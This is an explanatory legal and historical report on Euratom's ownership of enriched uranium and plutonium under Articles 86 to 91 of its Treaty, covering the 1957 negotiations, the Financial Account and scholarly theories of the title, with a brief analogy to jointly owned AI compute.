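# Euratom's ownership of nuclear fuel: legal title without possession, and what it implies for pooled compute

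## What are special fissile materials, and why does Euratom own them?

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an international organisation for civil nuclear energy. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded it through a treaty signed in Rome on 25 March 1957, which took effect on 1 January 1958. Its members today are the 27 states of the European Union. Euratom funds nuclear research, sets radiation safety standards, oversees the supply of nuclear fuel and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts it from its declared use.

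Euratom also owns nearly all the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in the member states, but holds very little of the material itself. Power companies, laboratories and fuel plants keep it on their premises, load it into reactors and use it up.

### Fissile material, enrichment and plutonium

An atom is fissile if its nucleus readily splits when a slow neutron hits it. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, so a large enough quantity of fissile material sustains a chain reaction. A reactor keeps that reaction steady and draws heat from it, while a bomb lets it grow out of control in about a millionth of a second.

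Uranium-235 is the only fissile substance that occurs in nature in useful amounts, and makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent of it, while a bomb typically needs around 90 percent. A plant that can produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material if its owners run the uranium through more times. In the 1950s the process was very expensive. American enrichment plants consumed about 12 percent of all the electricity generated in the United States in 1956, according to *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999), a study of the negotiations that led to Euratom.

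Plutonium is made inside reactors. As the fuel burns, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which is fissile. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a weapon. (Thorium similarly yields uranium-233.) Any country that runs uranium-fuelled power reactors therefore accumulates some plutonium, whether or not it wants a bomb. In May 1956, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a German minister that because reactors made plutonium as a by-product, everything would depend on how well the controls worked.

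The founders of Euratom based legal categories on this physics. Article 197 of the founding treaty, now in force as the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), defines special fissile materials as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233, and any substance that contains one of these. Source materials are natural uranium, depleted uranium (uranium with less than the natural share of uranium-235) and thorium. Euratom regulates the supply of source materials but does not own them, and national law determines who does.

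Under the definition, any uranium with a higher fissile share than natural uranium counts as enriched, so reactor fuel at 4 percent and weapon-grade metal at 90 percent fall into the same class.

Suppose a company sends natural uranium, which is 0.71 percent uranium-235, to an enrichment plant. It wants fuel with 4 percent uranium-235 and accepts depleted uranium with 0.25 percent as the by-product. Because enrichment doesn't change the total amount of uranium-235, each kilogram of fuel takes (4 − 0.25) / (0.71 − 0.25), or about eight, kilograms of natural uranium. Before enrichment, national law determines who owns all eight kilograms. Afterwards, Euratom owns the kilogram of enriched uranium but not the seven kilograms of depleted uranium. Euratom also owns the plutonium that forms in the fuel once it is in the reactor.

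### The Community and its institutions

Euratom, which lawyers call "the Community", has never merged into the European Union. It is a separate legal person, and the member states concluded its Treaty for an unlimited period. Article 106a applies the Union's institutional rules to Euratom, so the same Commission, Council, Parliament and Court of Justice serve both. In each member state, the Community can acquire and sell property as any company can, with the Commission acting on its behalf.

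The Commission, the executive, proposes legislation, employs the inspectors and can penalise companies that break the safeguards (the accounting, reporting and inspection rules for nuclear material). The Council, made up of national ministers, takes the larger decisions, such as whether to add a substance to the list of special fissile materials. The Court of Justice interprets the Treaty and hears challenges to what the Commission does. If someone refuses to let an inspector in, the Commission can ask the Court's president for an order, and the president must decide within three days.

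Euratom has one body, the Supply Agency, with no counterpart among the Union's general institutions. The Agency has a right of option on nuclear material produced in the Community, which lets it acquire the material before anyone else. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. It has its own legal personality and finances, but the Commission appoints its director-general, issues directives to it and can veto its decisions.

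States, companies and people hold the material that Euratom owns. The Treaty calls them "Member States, persons or undertakings", and this report calls them "operators" for short.

### Title, possession and use

Ownership, possession and the right to use a thing are separate, although the same person usually has all three. If a dentist leases a car, the leasing company has title, which means that it is the legal owner even if it never handles the car. The dentist has possession, because the car is in the dentist's garage. The dentist also has a right of use, and can decide when and where to drive the car without asking the company.

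The company's title still prevents the dentist from selling the car, and if the dentist's creditors try to seize it, the company can object that the dentist never owned it. But most of what the company can require of the dentist from month to month, such as a mileage limit, regular servicing or insurance, comes from the lease. If the lease left out a mileage limit, the company would have a hard time imposing one later, even though it owns the car.

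Euratom is in roughly the position of a company that leases a car to a dentist, though most of the differences leave Euratom with less than the company has. The dentist must return the car when the lease ends, but a nuclear operator has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to its obligations under the Treaty, and may burn the fuel until little of the original uranium-235 remains. Any gain or loss in the fuel's value falls on the operator who holds it, whereas a leasing company often carries the risk that used cars lose value. Operators are also bound by a treaty between states rather than by a lease they chose to sign, so Euratom cannot rewrite the terms with the next customer.

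### The quarrel over ownership

The six governments negotiated over Euratom from 1955 to early 1957, and ownership of the fuel was one of the last points they settled. The French delegation wanted the Community to own the material and to have a monopoly on supplying it. In public it argued that this would give everyone equal access and make controls effective. According to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, an account by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, the stronger motives were to keep Germany from building an independent nuclear industry and to secure cheap material for France's own plants. *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica* (Segers 2006) supports the first motive by quoting a French government note of April 1955, which recommended an association that would keep Germany from pursuing atomic work on its own. Many in Bonn read the plan the same way. German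 industry and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, saw French state planning in it, and according to Skogmar the Germans also feared it was a cover for control of their nuclear activities and for industrial espionage. The Spaak Report of 1956, the expert report on which the formal negotiations rested, was closer to the German position and outlined a system of leasing in place of permanent Community ownership. By the end of 1956 the French had conceded exceptions to the supply monopoly for cases in which Euratom could not deliver enough or charged too much, but they still described Community ownership as non-negotiable.

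The heads of government settled the question of fuel ownership in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957. According to Deschamps in *The Paris Conference*, the French premier, Guy Mollet, had called the meeting to clear the last obstacles to both Euratom and the Common Market, the wider economic community that the six were negotiating at the same time. A German Foreign Office memorandum of the following day, the *Vermerk des Auswärtigen Amts über die Aussenministerkonferenz in Paris* (1957), lists fuel ownership and the status of overseas territories as the main items for the leaders. In the compromise, as Skogmar describes it, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted Community ownership after much hesitation and got in return the clause that gives operators unlimited use and consumption. Ownership would also extend only to *special* fissile materials, which left out natural uranium and thorium. The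 official statement, the *Communiqué de presse de la conférence de Paris* (1957), covered the subject in one sentence.

### What the negotiators wanted from ownership

The *Note sur la propriété des matières fissiles dans l'Euratom* (1957) is the most useful document on why people cared so much about title when operators were going to keep and use the fuel anyway. This two-page paper by the conference secretariat dates from three weeks before the Paris meeting and lists the arguments that supporters of Community ownership were making.

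The argument they made most often was that, because the United States and Britain both based their own nuclear controls on ownership, a Community that owned its fuel could more easily persuade Washington to accept Euratom's inspectors in place of American ones. This was a reasonable guess about American wishes. In May 1956 the State Department had insisted that Euratom needed authority over the fuel as complete as if it owned it, and Skogmar found that this was the only condition the Americans placed on their cooperation. They had softened a little by February 1957, when Dulles told the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that the United States did not insist on ownership as such but would prefer it. There was also a reason in German party politics, since the Social Democrats, whose votes would help the project, supported Euratom on condition that it owned the material.

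The secretariat thought a different argument was perhaps the best one. The negotiators had designed the inspection rules around the nuclear technology of 1957. As technology changed, the rules might stop working, and the states would then have to negotiate new ones. If the Community owned the material, it would always have a legal basis for control, even in situations nobody had foreseen. This is the most ambitious claim anyone made for ownership, and because it is a prediction, the text of the Treaty alone cannot settle whether it was right.

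The secretariat made two other points in its note. First, France intended to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and if the Community owned all fissile material, a French test would destroy Community property, for which somebody would have to compensate the Community. The drafters avoided this problem by limiting Community ownership to material under safeguards, which do not cover material in military use. Second, the negotiators had written the treaty from the start so that the Community could either sell or lease material, so the secretariat expected that a decision for ownership would need little more than one extra article. The rules on supply and inspection were therefore already drafted when the heads of government decided who would own the fuel, and they had been designed to work without Community ownership.

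In 1961 Pierre Mathijsen, a legal adviser at Euratom, gave a simpler, political explanation for the Community's ownership in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*. He wrote that private ownership of nuclear material had seemed unacceptable when the Treaty was drafted, and that elsewhere, even in the United States, the government owned such material. This explains why companies did not own the fuel, but it does not fully explain why the Community did, since each of the six governments could have owned its own country's stock. The French wish to restrain Germany and the American wish to deal with a single authority explain that choice.

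The German foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, who had helped make the bargain, told journalists in Bonn the day after the Paris conference that the ownership question had been overrated and was in the end very theoretical. In the published version of his remarks (von Brentano 1957, in *Europa-Gemeinschaft*), he explained that users could use the fuel without restriction and that the Community could recall it only after proven misuse. He joked that whether the user was then the owner was a good subject for a doctoral thesis. Von Brentano was defending a concession to a sceptical public, so he had good reason to make it sound small. Still, his account of the users' freedom is close to the clause that the six governments signed a month later.

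His thesis topic now also applies to compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is expensive and, like uranium, can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. States that wanted a say in how it is used might buy it together and give legal title to a common body, while laboratories and companies in each country kept and ran the machines. What would the common body then control?

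## Which rights do Articles 86 to 91 give the Community, and which do they leave to operators?

Articles 86 to 91 set out the bargain that the heads of government struck in Paris, in a chapter that fills about a page of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Article 86 makes the Community the owner of the nuclear fuel, but Article 87 lets operators do nearly everything with it that an owner would want to do. Much of the remaining text deals with bookkeeping.

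### Article 86: how the Community becomes the owner

Under Article 86, the Community owns the special fissile materials that a member state, person or undertaking produces or imports, as long as the materials are subject to Euratom's safeguards. The Community does not buy the materials, and nobody has to sign a transfer or accept delivery on its behalf. Vassanelli (1969), in *Euratom*, a law-review survey of the organisation's powers, pointed out that ownership passes at the moment of production or import, even if the Community does not know the material exists. Imported enriched uranium therefore becomes the Community's property when it enters the Community's territory, and plutonium does so as a reactor produces it.

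The Community itself owns the material. Vassanelli wrote in passing that the Supply Agency holds the title, but the Agency is a separate legal person, and the Treaty only requires it to keep an account of the material in the Community's name.

Automatic ownership caused an early difficulty with leased fuel. According to Mathijsen, people first thought that Article 86 prevented Euratom from importing material on lease, because a foreign lessor would want to remain the owner but the Community would become the owner at the border. Euratom would have had to buy all its imported material, which cost more than leasing at the time. Mathijsen thought the drafters could not have intended this, and argued that the Community's title could exist alongside another party's ownership of the same fuel.

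Article 86 ties the Community's ownership to safeguards, so its property rights end where its power to control ends, as Mathijsen put it. Ownership therefore excludes military material. Under Article 84, safeguards may not extend to material intended for defence while a state is specially preparing it for that purpose, or afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

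Vassanelli found this boundary hard to draw. Article 84 does not specify exactly when special preparation begins or ends. It also leaves unclear whether inspectors may look at defence material that a state stores without an operational plan, and whether their powers return once material leaves a military site. Vassanelli raised these as problems for inspection, but under Article 86 they also make it unclear who owns a particular batch of plutonium. They are most likely to come up in France. According to a recital in Euratom safeguards legislation, reproduced in the online law collection Lexaris, some French installations and materials may become involved in production for defence and so need special safeguards procedures.

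If a government releases ten kilograms of plutonium from its weapons programme to a civil fuel plant, the Community becomes the owner on the wording of Article 86, because a member state produced the plutonium and safeguards now apply to it. Conversely, if a state takes civil plutonium and starts preparing it for a weapon, safeguards stop applying and the Community's ownership seems to stop with them. It is odd for an owner to lose material because its holder turns it to its most dangerous use. The state may still be breaking a promise, since countries that sell nuclear material to Europe often require that it stay in peaceful use, and Euratom has to see that such promises are kept.

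Apart from this, the chapter has no rule on how the Community's ownership ends. Splitting an atom of uranium-235 ends any ownership of that atom, but spent fuel is still a special fissile material, because Article 197 covers any substance that contains plutonium-239 or enriched uranium. Even a fuel rod that has burned until its uranium is no richer than natural uranium still contains plutonium. The Community therefore still owns what is left after an operator has used up most of the fuel's value.

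### Article 87: what operators may do

Article 87 gives operators "the unlimited right of use and consumption" of special fissile materials that have properly come into their possession. This right is subject to their obligations under the Treaty, in particular those on safeguards, the Agency's right of option, and health and safety.

The drafters needed to mention consumption because nuclear fuel produces heat only when its atoms split, so operators would gain very little from a right to use the fuel that didn't also let them consume it.

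The English text calls the right of use and consumption "unlimited", even though the same sentence limits it. Mathijsen and Vassanelli, who wrote before Britain joined and English became an official language of the Treaty, both translated the phrase as the "widest rights" of use and consumption, which fits those limits better. Under either wording, operators are free by default, and anyone who wants to restrict that freedom has to identify an obligation that does so.

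Article 87 makes the operator's right subject to obligations that the *Treaty* imposes, and doesn't mention instructions from the owner. If the Commission wanted a utility to stop putting plutonium in a certain type of reactor, it would need a rule in the Treaty, or in legislation made under it, that forbids this or allows the Commission to forbid it. On the wording of Article 87, the Community's ownership of the plutonium would not be enough.

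Euratom applies safeguards and the right of option to operators directly, but its health rules bind them mostly through national law. Its basic standards, which the Council adopted in 1959, set maximum radiation doses and required prior authorisation for certain uses of radioactive substances, such as putting them in food, cosmetics or toys. Each member state had to enact the standards, but Mathijsen reported that only Germany had done so by June 1961. Vassanelli complained that even in an emergency the Commission could only direct a member state to act by a deadline and take it to the Court of Justice if it failed, which might be far too slow once radiation had begun to spread. Although the Community owned the fuel, it had to act through national governments to protect people from it.

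The right of use also requires that the material have "properly" come into the operator's possession. The Treaty does not define the word, and Mathijsen translated it as "legally". The natural reading is that the operator must have produced the material lawfully or received it under a supply contract that complied with the Treaty. Article 86 puts no such condition on the Community's ownership. If a smuggler brings enriched uranium into Belgium, the Community becomes the owner just as it would if a power company had imported it, but the smuggler gets no right of use. The Community could therefore demand the uranium as its owner. For material in ordinary commercial use, the operator can answer such a demand by relying on its right of use under Article 87.

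Mathijsen thought the most important consequence of Community ownership was that holders cannot transfer ownership of the material to anybody else. If somebody sent it out of the Community without authorisation, Euratom could reclaim it as owner. Operators can still trade in this fuel because the Treaty treats the right to use it as valuable in itself. Under Article 57, when the Agency exercises its option on material that the Community already owns, it acquires the right to use and consume that material. For other materials, such as natural uranium, it acquires ownership. A utility that "sells" enriched uranium to another utility in the Community is therefore selling its right of use, and the Community owns the uranium before and after the sale.

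### Articles 88 and 89: the Financial Account

If the Community took ownership of a utility's fuel and nothing else happened, the utility would have paid a supplier for fuel that immediately became the Community's property. Articles 88 and 89 deal with this through the Special Fissile Materials Financial Account. Article 88 requires the Supply Agency to keep the account in the Community's name, and Article 89 sets out its entries.

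In this account, a credit is a claim to payment and a debit is a debt. When an operator produces or imports material that becomes the Community's property, the Agency credits its value to the operator and debits the Community. When the Community leaves material with an operator or puts it at an operator's disposal, the Agency debits the operator and credits the Community. If the operator returns the material, the Agency credits the operator again. Whoever has a positive balance may demand payment at once.

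The following example is illustrative. The companies and the prices are invented, and the entries follow Article 89.

A utility buys reactor fuel abroad for €40 million and imports it. The fuel becomes Community property, so the Community owes the utility €40 million. The Community leaves the fuel with the utility, so the utility owes the Community €40 million. The two debts cancel, and no money moves between the utility and the Community. The utility has paid its foreign supplier and has its fuel, as it would have without Euratom.

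After some time in the reactor, the fuel's value has fallen from €40 million to €15 million, while the account still stands at zero. Article 89(2) requires the Agency to record changes in value so that the Community makes neither a loss nor a gain, and any loss or gain falls on the holder. If A hands the half-used fuel back, it therefore gets a credit of €15 million. The Community then has fuel worth €15 million and a debt of the same amount, so it is no richer or poorer. A bears the €25 million loss, which would have fallen on the Community if A could claim the original €40 million, but A has been selling electricity in the meantime. If the price of fuel had risen before A loaded it, and the fuel had been worth €50 million, A would have received a credit of €50 million and kept the gain.

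In the second case, A passes the fuel to Company B without loading it, while it is still worth €40 million. Article 89 has no separate entry for a transfer between operators, so the simplest way to record it is to treat A as returning the fuel and B as receiving it from the Community.

| Step (illustrative, € million) | Community | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A imports the fuel and the Community becomes owner | −40 | +40 | 0 |
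| The Community leaves the fuel with A | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| **Balance while A holds the fuel** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| A gives up the fuel | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| B receives the fuel | +40 | 0 | −40 |
| **Balance after the transfer** | **0** | **+40** | **−40** |

A is now a creditor and B a debtor. A can demand €40 million straight away, and once B has paid, all the balances return to zero. The result is the same as if B had bought the fuel from A directly, except that every entry under Article 89 has the Community on one side. In principle, the Community owes A the money and has to collect it from B. Article 89 protects the Community from changes in the value of the fuel, but it has no rule for a debtor who cannot pay.

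Spent fuel is harder to fit into this scheme. It is often worth less than nothing, because somebody has to store it for a very long time and then bury or reprocess it. If the Community bore an owner's normal risks, it might face an enormous bill for Europe's nuclear waste. Article 89(2) seems to leave that cost with the holder, who bears any loss in value, including a fall from €40 million to below zero.

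Under Article 89(4), the Agency counts as an undertaking for the purposes of the chapter when it buys material for its own account. If the price then fell, the Agency would bear the loss like any other holder, and the Community as owner would again lose nothing.

### Does the Agency keep the account?

Article 88 of the Treaty, which is still in force, requires the account, but it is hard to find out whether anyone makes the entries.

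The Euratom Supply Agency's accounts for the 2021 financial year contain no entry for the Financial Account in either the statements or the notes (Euratom Supply Agency, 2022). The Agency reported total assets of €963,933. About €680,000 of that was money in the bank, and nearly all the rest was a computer system for managing supply contracts. The Agency had no unpaid claims on anyone and no contingent assets or liabilities to disclose. The €40 million of fuel in the example would be worth about 41 times the Agency's total assets.

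This is weaker evidence than it looks. The account is in the Community's name, so the Agency could record it separately from its own balance sheet. Most balances might also be zero. An operator's credit and debit cancel out as long as it holds the fuel it imported, and nothing remains outstanding if operators pay each other when fuel changes hands.

Commentators from the early years do not settle the matter either. Mathijsen described the entries in 1961, about a year after the Agency began operating in June 1960, but followed the text of the Treaty and gave no balances or examples. Vassanelli wrote in 1969 of the accounts "used in business transactions", which sounds like a description of practice, but referred readers to a 1958 commentary for the details. That commentary was written before the Agency began operating, so it could only have described how the system was supposed to work.

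The Financial Account may well have fallen out of use, or never have come into use. Article 89 contains no method for valuing the material, which would be a serious difficulty for something like the plutonium in spent fuel. At least one other financial provision in the Treaty has never operated. Article 54 allows the Agency to cover its costs with a charge on transactions, but according to the Euratom Supply Agency, the Council postponed that charge indefinitely in 1960 and the Commission has met the Agency's costs since then. This is a guess from indirect evidence, because the public record doesn't show whether the Agency keeps the account today.

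The lack of a working account probably makes little difference to operators. The account was meant to ensure that Community ownership cost them nothing, and buyers and sellers can achieve the same result by paying each other under ordinary contracts. A working account would, however, give the Community a running list of who held its property and what it was worth. Euratom's inspectors already collect information on the material's location and quantity, but under safeguards rules that would apply in the same way if the operators were the owners.

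### Article 90: who can change the rules

Article 90 allows the Council to adjust the provisions on the Community's right of ownership "where new circumstances so require". A member state or the Commission asks for the change, the Commission makes a proposal, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and the Council then has to agree unanimously.

Changing the rules under Article 90 is easier than making a normal Treaty amendment, which every member state must ratify and which may involve a parliamentary vote or a referendum. The ministers can approve an Article 90 change themselves, but each government has a veto, whether or not its country has a nuclear industry.

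The Lisbon Treaty, which reorganised the European Union in 2009, did not alter this procedure. Grunwald's *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (2010), a review of Euratom law by a senior legal adviser at the Commission, found that Lisbon left the powers of the Council and Parliament in Articles 4 to 106 as they were. Parliament has gained a much larger role in most Union legislation, but the Council still only has to consult it on the ownership of nuclear fuel. Germany, Ireland, Hungary, Austria and Sweden responded to the lack of change in the Euratom Treaty by calling for a conference to update it. Fouquet's *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View* notes that the Euratom Treaty, unlike the other founding treaties, has never been significantly reformed. Article 86 reads today as it did when Vassanelli quoted it in 1969, apart from small differences in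 the English translation.

It is unclear how far an "adjustment" could go. Vassanelli thought that the states might one day take over ownership from the Community, once there was a reliable system of inspection and every country felt sure of its share of the benefits, but expected them to do this by renegotiating the Treaty. This suggests that ending Community ownership would be more than an adjustment. It is also unclear whether the Council could use Article 90 to narrow the operators' right of use. Article 90 covers provisions "relating to the Community's right of ownership". Article 87 is arguably one of them, because it defines how much of that right is left, but it could also be read as protecting the operators and therefore as outside the Council's reach.

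Article 90 also bears on the conference secretariat's 1957 argument that ownership would give the Community a basis for control when the inspection rules fell short. The secretariat was worried about the "new circumstances" that Article 90 covers, and under that article the governments respond to them by unanimous vote. If the drafters had expected the Commission to respond by giving orders as the owner's representative, they could have said so in the article.

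This doesn't entirely defeat the secretariat's argument. Article 90 is about changing the ownership rules, and the Commission might still be able to rely on the existing ones in a situation that nobody foresaw. Article 2(f) of the Treaty lists exercising the right of ownership among the Community's tasks. However, the Community has very few ways to act as owner, because Article 2 requires it to carry out its tasks "as provided in this Treaty", and Article 87 gives operators nearly complete freedom.

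### Article 91: everything else

Under Article 91, the law of each member state determines who owns anything that the chapter does not vest in the Community. This includes the reactor, the land under it, the turbines and the metal tubes around the fuel pellets, as well as source materials and military material not subject to safeguards.

In a French or Finnish power station, national law therefore determines who owns the building and who may mortgage it, while the Treaty determines who owns the enriched uranium inside.

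National law also governs many questions about the material that the Community does own. The chapter has no rules on how two companies make a valid contract for fuel, how a warehouse should look after it, or what happens if somebody damages it. A court hearing such a dispute would have to look to national law for most of the answers, though it could not use national law to find that anyone other than the Community owned the material under Article 86.

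### Who has which rights?

This arrangement can be compared with the standard list of what owners normally have, which the Oxford legal scholar A. M. Honoré set out in the essay "Ownership" (1961). "Ownership" divides full ownership into eleven "incidents", which are the rights, powers and burdens that an outright owner has in any developed legal system. Most are rights, such as possession and use. Two are burdens, namely a duty not to use the thing harmfully and the risk that creditors may take it. Someone can lack several incidents and still own the thing, as a company does when it leases out a car.

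The table applies Honoré's list to special fissile materials that an operator has properly acquired. "Doubtful" marks the cases where Articles 86 to 91 do not give a clear answer.

| Incident | Who holds it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Possession (physical control of the thing) | Operator | Article 87 protects material that has properly come into its possession |
| Use (using the thing oneself) | Operator | Article 87 |
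| Management (deciding who uses the thing, and how) | Operator for its own use; **doubtful** for use by others | Article 87, but the Agency has powers over supply |
| Income (earnings from the thing) | Operator | Article 87; the chapter provides for no rent |
| Capital (power to consume, destroy or sell the thing) | Operator may consume it and keeps its value; **doubtful** who may sell the title | Articles 87 and 89(2) |
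| Security (protection from having the thing taken away) | Both | The Commission may withdraw material as a penalty; changing the Community's title takes Article 90 or a new treaty |
| Transmissibility (passing one's interest to a successor) | **Doubtful** for the operator | Article 57 treats the right of use as transferable, but Chapter 8 has no rule on successors |
| Absence of term (no fixed end date) | Both | Neither right has an expiry date |
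| Duty not to use the thing harmfully | Operator | Health and safety obligations under Article 87 |
| Liability to execution (creditors may seize the thing) | **Doubtful** | The Community's property has special protection; the chapter does not mention the right of use |
| Residuary character (getting back the rights that others lose) | Probably the Community, but **doubtful** | Follows from Articles 86 and 87 together; no article states it |

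Operators clearly get more than the Community does. They have possession, use, income and the economic value, and Vassanelli concluded that consumers of nuclear material exercised "all economic controls" over it. They also bear the burdens. The European convention on nuclear accidents that Mathijsen described in 1961 made the operator of an installation solely liable for damage to third parties, even if the operator was not at fault, so the fuel's owner did not have to pay.

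An operator cannot sell the title to the material, because the Community holds it. The Community can legally sell property, but it is hard to see what it could sell to a buyer inside its territory. The operator would keep its right of use, and Article 86 would presumably make the Community the owner anyway. The power to sell the title seems useful in practice only when material leaves the Community.

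The chapter does not cover mergers, inheritance or the sale of a whole company, so it is unclear whether these count as transfers that involve the Agency. If two utilities merge, the new company presumably takes over the right of use, since otherwise the fuel in a running reactor would have no lawful user, even if only briefly.

Mathijsen noted that nobody may seize the Community's property by legal or administrative means without authorisation from the Court of Justice. A bank that has lent money to a utility therefore can't seize the uranium the utility holds without that authorisation. It might, however, try to seize the utility's right to use the uranium, which accounts for nearly all of the value. Articles 86 to 91 don't prevent this or explain how it would work.

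The last incident matters most for control. When a lease ends, the tenant's rights return to the landlord without anyone transferring them. If an operator loses its right of use, because the Commission has withdrawn the material as a penalty or because the operator never acquired it properly, the Community's ownership remains. In that sense the Community probably does have the residuary right.

But a right to get the material back when an operator's right ends is different from a right to decide what the operator does with it in the meantime. Suppose an engineer finds a use for enriched uranium that nobody thought of in 1957 and no Euratom rule mentions. On the text of Article 87, the operator may go ahead, because it has an unlimited right of use and no Treaty obligation prevents it. If the Community wants to stop the operator, it has to find or make a rule that does so.

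## What kind of ownership is this, according to legal scholars?

At least two German doctoral students wrote on the topic von Brentano had jokingly proposed. Peter Böhm's thesis at Saarbrücken (1959) covered international rules on owning nuclear material, and Ulrich Knappmann's at Münster (1964) compared Euratom's ownership with ownership under the German Civil Code. Other lawyers, mostly German and Dutch, wrote about it until the mid-1970s. Nearly all accepted that operators get the economic benefit of the fuel, but they disagreed about what to call the part the Community keeps. Two Dutch authors, Kapteyn and VerLoren van Themaat, called it a legal "curiosum".

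Two surveys classify scholars' theories of Euratom's ownership. One is *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* (1973), a German article on nuclear controls. The other, by Supply Agency official André Bouquet, appeared in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 68* (2001) and draws on a 1993 Dutch book by E. Domsdorf. Bouquet had not consulted all the older works, and the two surveys sometimes assign the same scholar to different theories.

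### Who is the real owner?

Under the German Civil Code, the owner of a thing may do what it likes with it and exclude everyone else, unless the law or someone else's rights prevent this. A utility has most of these powers over its fuel, and the Community has very few.

Kurt Ballerstedt concluded that the operators are the real owners in civil law. He thought the drafters used the word "ownership" by mistake and that Article 86 gives the Community only a collection of public powers. Bouquet compares the operator's rights under Article 87 to the three rights of an owner in Roman law, which are to use a thing, to take its fruits, and to dispose of it or use it up. Ballerstedt's view also has support from a German rule on usufruct, the right to use another's property and take its fruits. When the property is goods that get used up, such as a store of grain, the Civil Code makes the user the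 owner, who must repay their value when the right ends.

Knappmann similarly described the title as a bare right of control. This explains why the Community's ownership depends on safeguards. According to Bouquet, the Community stops owning the fissile material in nuclear waste when Euratom decides that the material can't practically be recovered and ends safeguards on it. An ordinary owner doesn't lose property by ceasing to inspect it. But the safeguards chapter already gives the Community its powers of inspection. Lawyers usually assume that every article of a treaty has some effect, and it is hard to see what Article 86 adds on Knappmann's theory.

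Norbert Pelzer (1962) and Heinz Haedrich (1965) took the opposite view, that Euratom is the owner in civil law and operators merely possess the material. The wording of Article 86 supports this view. An owner can also grant others very extensive rights and remain the owner, as a landlord does with a 99-year lease. But unlike a landlord, the Community collects no rent and may get back only spent fuel.

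Several scholars looked for something in between. In 1957, Meyer-Cording wrote of formal "book" ownership, which exists in the accounts rather than over the physical material. This would fit the Financial Account described in Articles 88 and 89, but the Agency does not keep one. The Commission told the European Parliament in 1988 that those articles had never been put into effect because of decisions that the Council and Commission took in 1958–60, and it confirmed this in 1992. Bouquet adds that nobody had complained, since the Community's balance would always have been zero. Meyer-Cording's theory can still describe what the drafters planned, but not how the Community's ownership has worked in practice.

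Domsdorf puts the French jurist Georges Vedel in a related group, for his 1957 article on the Treaty's property regime. This group holds that the ownership is purely formal, has no effects in private law, and serves to secure the Community's competence, or legal authority to act, over supply, safeguards and safety. Such a title might still matter between the Community and a member state, for instance when they dispute who may sign a treaty on nuclear material, even if it changes nothing between the Community and a utility. The Court of Justice relied on the title in such a dispute in 1978.

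Mattern and Raisch (1961) thought that the Treaty divides ownership by function and creates a new kind of right. They insisted that the Community's part has real content in private law, because otherwise the drafters would have chosen a word other than "ownership". The Dutch scholar Feenstra compared the arrangement to feudal landholding, in which the lord had superior title and the vassal the use of the land. The comparison fits the division well, although a feudal lord usually got services or payments in return.

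Böhm is harder to place, because *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* cites him for the view that the Community's ownership has legal but no economic content, while Domsdorf groups him with Ballerstedt. In a 1962 article that Vassanelli quotes, Böhm called the Community's ownership "devoid of all legal characteristics of the traditional institution of ownership" and thought one could understand it only in relation to the member states' national law. Rudolf Lukes argued in 1974 that Community law alone defines the title and that the title is the sum of all the Community's powers to intervene. Under Lukes's definition, the title cannot be the source of any further power, because it is just the sum of powers that other articles grant.

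### The leasing puzzle

Mathijsen called the Community's property rights "essentially, of an administrative nature". He inferred this partly from the Financial Account and used it to solve the early problem with leased fuel. Three propositions produce that problem:

1. A company or government that leases out uranium remains its owner.
2. Article 86 makes the Community the owner of enriched uranium that anyone imports.
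3. Two parties cannot each be the sole owner of the same uranium.

If all three are true, a foreign lessor loses ownership of its uranium once the uranium crosses the border, so nobody will lease any to Europe. Mathijsen kept the first two propositions and gave up the third. The lessor could then be the ordinary owner and the Community the administrative owner. Their rights wouldn't conflict because they were of different kinds.

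His main argument, that the drafters could not have wanted to force Euratom to buy, isn't very strong, since people who draft a treaty in a hurry can overlook things. The Community could also have become the full owner and given the lessor a contractual promise to return the material. A lessor would have found this less attractive, because a promise usually protects the lessor less than ownership does if the other side goes bankrupt or breaks the promise.

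An agreement that Euratom and the United States made on 11 June 1960 is better evidence for coexistence. It confirmed that the American government could lease material to Europe and still own it without violating the Treaty. It also allowed the Community to enforce its own ownership rights, without prejudice to those of the United States. Bouquet describes this as dividing public ownership between the two authorities and leaving consumption to the users. The head of the Supply Agency reported in 1974 that the arrangement had caused no practical problems.

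The agreement has since expired and could not amend the Treaty. Still, it shows that the two parties most concerned thought two titles could exist over the same fuel. The words "without prejudice" suggest that the Community's title would have given way if the titles had conflicted.

The theories give different answers for a lessor without such an agreement. Under Mathijsen's theory, any foreign owner can lease enriched uranium into the Community and remain the owner. If Pelzer and Haedrich were right, the lessor would presumably need a special agreement or have to accept only a contractual right to get the uranium back. In 2001, Bouquet thought the question might return, because new Russian laws allowed the import of foreign spent fuel and Russian suppliers might want to lease fuel to Western users and take it back afterwards.

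### Selling, reclaiming and seizing the fuel

The three practical consequences Mathijsen drew from the Community's title are a good test of the theories, because some theories cannot explain all three.

**Holders cannot transfer ownership.** This follows if the Community is the owner. If Ballerstedt was right, operators could sell the fuel outright, but the Supply Agency would still have to conclude the contract. Mathijsen wrote only that ownership "reinforces" Euratom's monopoly on sales. The title may matter a little more when no sale takes place. In many legal systems, someone who possesses a thing in good faith for long enough becomes its owner. Domsdorf thought the Community's title might prevent this for nuclear material, or at least limit the possessor to a right of use.

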